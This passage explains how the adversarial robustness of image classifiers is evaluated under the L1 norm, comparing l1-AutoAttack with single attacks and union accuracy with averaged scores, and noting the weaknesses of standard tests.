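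A single attack is still a poor substitute for an ensemble such as l1-AutoAttack. Shirian and colleagues tested both on 1,000 images that an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified correctly, with a budget of 4. l1-AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5% of the images and one run of l1-APGD on 96.2%, so the single attack left 38 images unbroken instead of 15.

L1 still gets less attention than the other norms. The public ranking RobustBench began in 2020 with L-infinity and L2 but not L1, and some papers on robustness to several norms leave L1 out. *Generalist++* (2025) reports a "union" score that averages accuracy under L-infinity and L2 attacks. In *S2O*, as in most of this research, union accuracy is the share of images the network still classifies correctly under every attack in all three norms. The two scores can differ a lot. If a network's accuracy is 50% under L-infinity attacks and 70% under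 L2 attacks, the average is 60%, but it can classify at most 50% of images correctly under both.

An evaluation that leaves out L1 can miss the norm under which a network is least robust. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that worst-case accuracy over several norms was on average 23.5 points lower than accuracy under L-infinity alone. For models trained against L-infinity attacks, L1 was consistently the weakest norm. The L-infinity figures may still be correct, since they measure robustness under only one norm. The size of the gap also depends on the radii. Croce and Hein's L-infinity-trained network kept 16.0% accuracy at an L1 radius of 8 and 4.9% at 12.

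The standard test also has two known weaknesses. The masked network still scores 16.9% under l1-AutoAttack, although researchers already knew that its defence did not work. An unusual defence therefore needs an attack designed for it. Networks trained with l1-APGD also have a small advantage, because l1-AutoAttack relies mainly on the same attack. Croce and Hein's L1 network scored 60.3% under l1-AutoAttack but 59.7% under the five other attacks combined.
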